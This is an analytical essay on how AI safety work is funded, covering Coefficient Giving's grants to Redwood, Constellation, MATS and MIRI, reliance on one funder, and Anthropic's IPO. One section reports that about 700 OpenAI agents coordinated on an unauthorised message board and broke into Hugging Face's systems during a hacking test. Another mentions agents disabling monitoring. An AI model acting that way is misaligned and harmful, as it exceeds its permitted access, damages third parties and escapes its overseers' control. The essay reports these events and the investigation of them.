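Open Philanthropy made four early grants to Redwood for general support, totalling $9.42 million. The EA Forum entry on Redwood puts support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at nearly $1.3 million by mid-2022, so Open Philanthropy had supplied almost nine-tenths of the two funders' combined support. It then added $10.7 million over 18 months, followed by $5.3 million in 2023, when Redwood was shrinking. The money let the founders act on a bad plan, though it didn't force Redwood to grow too fast in its first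 years.

Shlegeris was still uneasy about money in 2025. He was considering spending $1 million on a dataset, but worried that he could get it for half that if someone spent a couple of weeks on it. Friends at Open Philanthropy seemed to think he should feel confident about funding, but he told Greenblatt that he didn't. He was afraid of wasting money even on a project that he thought the funder might value at $10 million. The head of an organisation in this position may be too cautious even if the funder has never refused a request.

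In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that its grantmakers Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. This was one of the cases where it had encouraged a grantee to think bigger. The same month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. The figures are compatible if $36 million covers one year, since two years would then come to $72 million.

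The new funding is nearly three times the earlier grants combined. Even if Redwood had tripled its staff since mid-2025, it would have about $1 million a year for each employee. Some of this will pay for computing, which is expensive, but Redwood is being asked to grow quickly for a second time. Its research direction is clearer than it was in 2021, and its leaders have given up on large projects before. Shlegeris's main lesson from the first attempt was to work out what Redwood should do before hiring many people to do it. Greenblatt, by contrast, worries that Redwood has come to favour manageable projects too much and should take on more ambitious ones.

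### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

Redwood's standing is much higher than it was in 2023. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk works for METR, as Cotra now does. Greenblatt took part under a contract with METR, so Redwood contributed one senior person to an investigation that METR largely staffed.

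The three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents did.

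OpenAI decided whom to invite and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list a longer period, 26 June to 13 July. They also state that, apart from cases they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes them as saying they took no payment from the company. Philanthropic funding made that easier, because neither organisation needed OpenAI as a client.

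Redwood Research also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its staff need access to such companies to study their systems. That could make them reluctant to criticise the companies, but so far it doesn't seem to have done so. Redwood's blog has questioned whether OpenAI is properly handling agents that disable monitoring, and whether Google DeepMind deliberately trains its models on their written reasoning.

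### Constellation's shared office

Constellation began as an office that Redwood ran for itself and for other people working on AI risk. Thomas co-founded it and became its chief executive when he left Redwood. The Org's *Nate Thomas* now describes him as a former chief executive and an adviser. By November 2026 Nicole Ross was Constellation's interim chief executive. She used to lead its events team, and before that she worked at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell.

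Constellation says in a job advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Lead* (2026), that the field lacks people and that its organisations aren't capable enough and don't cooperate enough. It therefore recruits and trains people, helps founders start and expand organisations, and brings researchers together. It does much of this by having them work in the same building. More than 250 people use the office each week, according to another job advertisement, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*. Constellation employs an executive chef, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI has praised the conversations at lunch.

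People can get into Constellation through a fellowship, an incubator for new organisations or a short visit. Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* says the organisation also rents workspace to people from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments whose work fits its mission. Its staff decide what fits, which matters a good deal to newcomers because many of the people who might hire or fund them already work there. Some critics think such offices narrow the range of opinion in the field.

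The main fellowship, Astra, places newcomers with experienced researchers for five months. A listing for the 2026 round, *Astra Fellowship*, offers $8,400 a month for living expenses and about $15,000 a month for research costs such as computing. That totals roughly $117,000 per fellow, excluding staff and space. At least six of Constellation's listed mentors work at Coefficient Giving, including Mendel, who helped recommend Redwood's latest grant. Fellows therefore have an advantage over equally good applicants in other cities, because they get to know people who may later judge their proposals, and those grantmakers see them at work.

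Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Many of them would probably have found such jobs anyway, since the fellowship selects people who already want to do this work. Shlegeris makes the same point about Redwood's course.

Constellation's leaders have chosen to work with both the AI companies and their critics. The team behind Astra supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, which give researchers access to people and models they would struggle to reach on their own. The fellowships also make Constellation partly a recruiting channel for companies whose risks it wants to reduce.

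Coefficient Giving has been a major funder of Constellation, which also charges fees to users of its office. Constellation describes itself as an independent nonprofit, but doesn't name its donors in its descriptions of its mission, programmes and staff. Naming them would make its independence easier to judge, particularly while a former Coefficient Giving employee is in charge.

### How MATS trains researchers

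MATS began at Stanford in late 2021, when student organisers arranged for a handful of people to study under Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI. Ryan Kidd, who trained as a physicist in Australia, and Christian Smith took over the following year and are now co-executive directors. They thought many capable people wanted to do alignment research but had nobody to teach them, while experienced researchers had little time to recruit and look after students. MATS does most of the recruiting and student support so that mentors can concentrate on the research.

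Applicants choose the mentors they want to work with. Mentors set many of the tests, interview the strongest candidates and have a large say in whom to accept. The fellows then spend about three months on a research project, mostly in Berkeley, with a stipend, housing and a computing budget. They meet their mentor regularly, and a research manager helps them plan and notices when they are stuck. At the end they present their results, and many receive funding to continue for another six months or more. By then they usually have a paper or a draft to show employers, and a reference from someone those employers know.

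MATS had about 30 fellows in the summer of 2022 and 60 a year later, and it planned for 120 in the summer of 2026. Kidd and Smith don't set the fellows' research topics, but they shape the research through their choice of mentors. In 2024 MATS staff published interviews with 31 people from across AI safety about whom they wanted to hire. Many preferred people who could quickly run and improve on experiments to people with new theories. MATS already trained many researchers of this kind, and the interviews gave it a reason to continue. This focus helps fellows find jobs, but it also means the programme tends to produce more of what existing organisations already do, although MATS still takes some people with unusual ideas.

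MATS alumni have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Others have started organisations, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research nonprofit Timaeus. Redwood gets both recruits and labour from MATS. MATS fellows worked on one of Redwood's larger studies, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt say Redwood has hired people partly to supervise the fellows.

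Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of MATS in its early years and probably provided most of its budget. In 2022 it gave several million dollars through other nonprofits because MATS was not yet a separate legal organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors have given smaller amounts. A large cut by Coefficient Giving would therefore also affect groups that receive none of its money but hire from MATS, including the AI companies.

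## MIRI and the dispute over reliance on one funder

MIRI is older than Open Philanthropy and now works without its money. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost $15 million between 2016 and 2020 but has published no grant to it since, although the funder's AI giving has grown many times over. Since 2020, MIRI has turned from research to persuading governments and the public to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. Its history is a fair test of whether a safety organisation can carry on without the field's main funder, and of what it loses by doing so.

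### MIRI's leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute. He wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute began to study how to make such a system safe. Several people ran it over the next decade, including Michael Vassar, its president from 2009. Luke Muehlhauser took charge in 2011. He sold the institute's annual conference, renamed the institute MIRI and spent its small budget on mathematical research.

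Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, and Malo Bourgon replaced Soares in 2023. MIRI said the second change partly formalised the existing arrangement, since Bourgon had run the organisation day to day for years. Soares added that morale had been low and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. New public interest in AI had opened political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon would make better use of them. Bourgon doesn't sit on the board, which Yudkowsky chairs. Soares, Bourgon and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a separate research budget.

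### Open Philanthropy's doubts and grants

Before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers on agent foundations. Most of them doubted that the problems mattered much for real AI systems and thought MIRI had made limited progress on them. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what a bright graduate student with no supervisor might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of AI long before most people took them seriously.

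In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI had by then published a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method works like a betting market in which a contract on each statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price is the statement's probability. The paper's algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a computable, reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A trader could profit forever from a predictable pattern in mathematics that the prices failed to reflect, so the prices must come to reflect it, often long before anyone finds a proof. A machine learning researcher whose judgement Open Philanthropy trusted thought highly of this result. Open Philanthropy stayed sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but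 it now saw a real chance that the work would prove very valuable, and few other people were doing anything like it.

Two larger grants followed, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. About $1.5 million of the second came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. A committee that compared the needs of effective altruist organisations set the size of both grants, so MIRI's biggest grant did not show that the sceptical reviewers had changed their minds.

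The 2020 grant ran out in 2022, and MIRI's relationship with Open Philanthropy seems to have ended quietly. Since 2017 MIRI had put most of its effort into an engineering-heavy research programme, which it kept largely secret for fear of helping others build dangerous systems. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had largely failed. By 2022 MIRI also had plenty of money from other donors. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. When it next needed donors, MIRI was campaigning to halt the work of companies that many of Open Philanthropy's other grantees advise.

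### The campaign for a halt

MIRI's leaders think that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that researchers are learning too slowly to find out before a company builds one. They expect a system with the wrong goals to kill everyone. If they are right, another good research team won't help much, because researchers need more time. Governments could give them that time by agreeing to halt progress towards such systems. As a fallback, MIRI proposes an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects if governments later decide they must.

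Until 2023, MIRI's leaders had more hope for technical research than for diplomacy. The launch of ChatGPT and the public response to Yudkowsky's article in Time changed their minds about what politicians might accept. One colleague recorded a dissent in the new strategy, arguing that research was still MIRI's real advantage and that AI companies would be easier to influence than legislators over the next few years.

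Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. MIRI's technical governance team then drafted an international agreement. It would ban large training runs and require the owners of all but small clusters of AI chips to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them. Bourgon gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025.

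Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, objected that MIRI's story had barely changed since before modern neural networks. Today's models learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it, which nobody expected of the hand-built systems Yudkowsky once imagined. MIRI's staff reply that their argument was always about how capable a system is and how precisely anyone can set its goals, whatever its design, and that developers understand a trained network less well than a program they wrote themselves. This reply shows that MIRI's view is consistent, but it doesn't settle how often training on human writing produces dangerous goals, which a forecast of near-certain extinction depends on.

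For several years MIRI funded itself from the gifts it received in 2020 and 2021. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered $1.6 million if other donors matched it. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million, enough for 15 months at the $8 million it planned to spend in 2026. It wanted enough for two years. It didn't know whether it could afford to hire one or two new people in communications or many more. With its latest grant, Redwood can spend more than four times as much a year as MIRI.

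Some prospective donors asked for a list of MIRI's projects, what each had cost and which had worked. A MIRI employee answered that the organisation wants to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. Donors who want a specific product, the employee said, should give elsewhere. The employee counted the book and the early agent foundations work as successes, and described the failed research push as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. MIRI is still free to make such bets, but the richer parts of the field outgrew it in 2026.

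### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

Estimates from August 2026 allow a rough calculation of how much the field relies on Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
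| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic total in 2025 and expects to supply about 56% in 2026. The total excludes spending by governments and by the safety teams inside AI companies. It also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, so Coefficient Giving's true shares are probably a little higher. The 2026 figures are rough, because Longview's doubles what it moved in the first half of the year and the OpenAI Foundation's includes work on biosecurity and on AI's effects on young people. Even so, no other funder could have replaced Coefficient Giving in 2025, when all the others together gave less than half as much.

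### What happens to subjects the funder leaves

In June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects that Open Philanthropy had been funding on its behalf, including the possible moral status of digital minds and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Moskovitz said that supporting a controversial cause used up his and Tuna's attention and goodwill as well as their money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and a conference venue in Berkeley through Lightcone Infrastructure, thought that the withdrawal went beyond the official list to include much of the community around LessWrong and policy work with American conservatives. Lightcone lost this support and had to ask the public for $3 million.

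This is the critics' best evidence. Open Philanthropy's staff had judged these subjects worth funding, and two people then ruled them out for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the work. Their decision would have had little effect in a field with five equal funders. If Habryka is right about the conservatives, the timing was also poor, since Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress seven months later.

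Work on most of the abandoned subjects has continued, though. Longview now has a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animals' welfare, is still operating, and its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In 2026 Habryka started Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute $20 million this year. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its first donors, so Moskovitz is now funding grants chosen by one of his sharpest critics. These groups took a year or two to find new money, and a smaller organisation without Lightcone's following might have closed in the meantime.

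### A few dozen grantmakers

Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they distributed the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each would be responsible for an average of $30–60 million. Coefficient Giving has been hiring, and by August it had about 70 staff working on AI safety, though probably not all of them recommend grants.

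Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded to a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding for a year or two. The critic had guessed that the funder had perhaps one person working full-time on technical safety. Favaloro added that when his colleagues looked for good projects they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to start. He promised more staff and an open call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* followed in 2025, with about $40 million available. His point about the scarcity of projects is weaker than it sounds, because a funder with so little time to look was badly placed to judge how many there were.

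A harsher criticism came from the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and ran short of money in 2025. He checked the careers of the AI safety staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also found four people with research backgrounds for every one from advocacy, and he thinks this is why US AI governance has three researchers for each advocate. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where applicants were told in advance how many points each result would earn. He complained that AI safety funders never told him how many meetings with officials or changes to bills they expected for their money. If he had known, he might have refused the money or planned differently.

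He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he sent his criticism to the five funders before publishing it, and he says their corrections did not change his main point. He concedes that his remedy is harder to apply to policy work, because a homelessness programme can count the people it houses, while a policy paper might reduce the risk of catastrophe without anyone ever finding out. If funders awarded points for meetings in Congress, grantees would arrange more meetings. But funders could publish what they hope a grant will achieve, and tell rejected applicants why, without scoring anything, and grantees would then know which refusals reflect a judgement of their work.

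Hazell, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, defends its record by saying that some organisations and careers would not have started without it. This is convincing for CSET and Horizon, but less so for training programmes, whose recruits already wanted to work in the field. Even when an organisation exists only because of a grant, a different grant might have helped the field more, such as one to pay for the advocates that the Center for AI Policy wanted to hire.

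### People who move between the funder and its grantees

Muehlhauser went from running MIRI to working for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Most moves have been in the other direction, from Open Philanthropy to its grantees. Toner is now at CSET, Cotra at METR and Ross at Constellation. Others have joined the companies that grantees study. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Joe Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic too.

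Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The funder disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Few foundations disclose this much, but the disclosure only let outsiders see the conflict of interest, and the grant went ahead. Now that so few people have to approve a grant, it matters more that anyone with close ties to a grantee stays out of the decision.

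MIRI's case suggests that these moves don't mainly produce favours for old colleagues. Muehlhauser was already at Open Philanthropy when it published an unfavourable assessment of research he had overseen, and it has published no grant to MIRI since 2020, even though MIRI now works on governance, his own subject. Shared assumptions are probably a bigger problem than favouritism. People who have worked in the same few offices tend to find the same projects promising, and an applicant from outside has to explain much more. But someone who has run a research organisation can spot a bad plan more easily than a career philanthropist, and the field is so small that a ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who know it best.

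Grantees have disagreed with the funder in public. Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and a member of Resolution's new team wrote that delaying superintelligence matters more than technical research. These cases count against the idea that funding keeps grantees quiet, but they are a biased sample. Russell has tenure, and Habryka and MIRI had other donors when they made their strongest criticisms. The sample leaves out any heads of small groups who kept quiet because their grants were coming up for renewal, and nobody can count them.

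### Anthropic's shares and the new donors

An organisation's funders can share the same sources of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five supporters, including Coefficient Giving and CSET, which Coefficient Giving has also funded. The other three overlap too. The AI Safety Fund started with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors including Eric Schmidt, who also backs Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn, who also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI is still better protected than a group with one funder, because Moskovitz, Schmidt and Tallinn are unlikely to lose interest at the same time.

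They do share an investment in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. Funders connected to these four investors supplied about 86% of the AI safety grants in the 2025 estimates. Some of the investors may have sold shares since, but for years the main donors to independent AI safety work have also been early backers of one of the companies it examines.

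Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A New York Times article from the same day, partly reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), gives the fullest account of Moskovitz's stake in the company. He and Tuna moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. It would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

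Good Ventures could hold the shares, but public records don't show whether it does. The most recent tax return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, when the foundation had assets of $7.9 billion. If Good Ventures does hold the shares, the amount it can give to AI safety rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The effect would be much the same if another nonprofit holds them and the couple direct its grants.

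Stan argued in September that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. One worry is that a crash would shrink the money for outside research when companies under pressure might be cutting corners. Another is that grantees would go easy on Anthropic, but there is little sign of this, and the risk to their budgets is easier to establish. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood publicly pointed out that Anthropic had loosened its own security requirements shortly before announcing that it was applying them. Redwood later received its largest grant. Moskovitz himself told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Redwood's part in the investigation of OpenAI doesn't help to settle whether grantees are soft on Anthropic, since OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor.

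New donors will reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient Giving but add to that risk. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that such giving was already a large expense in the accounts the company gave investors. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

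Anthropic also plans its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval, or about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the examples it gives are help for workers and large gifts to traditional nonprofits. A safety group that took this money would depend far more directly on a company it might need to criticise than Redwood depends on Moskovitz's old investment. Donors could remove much of the problem by selling their shares and promising cash grants several years ahead, so that grantees' budgets no longer moved with Anthropic's share price.
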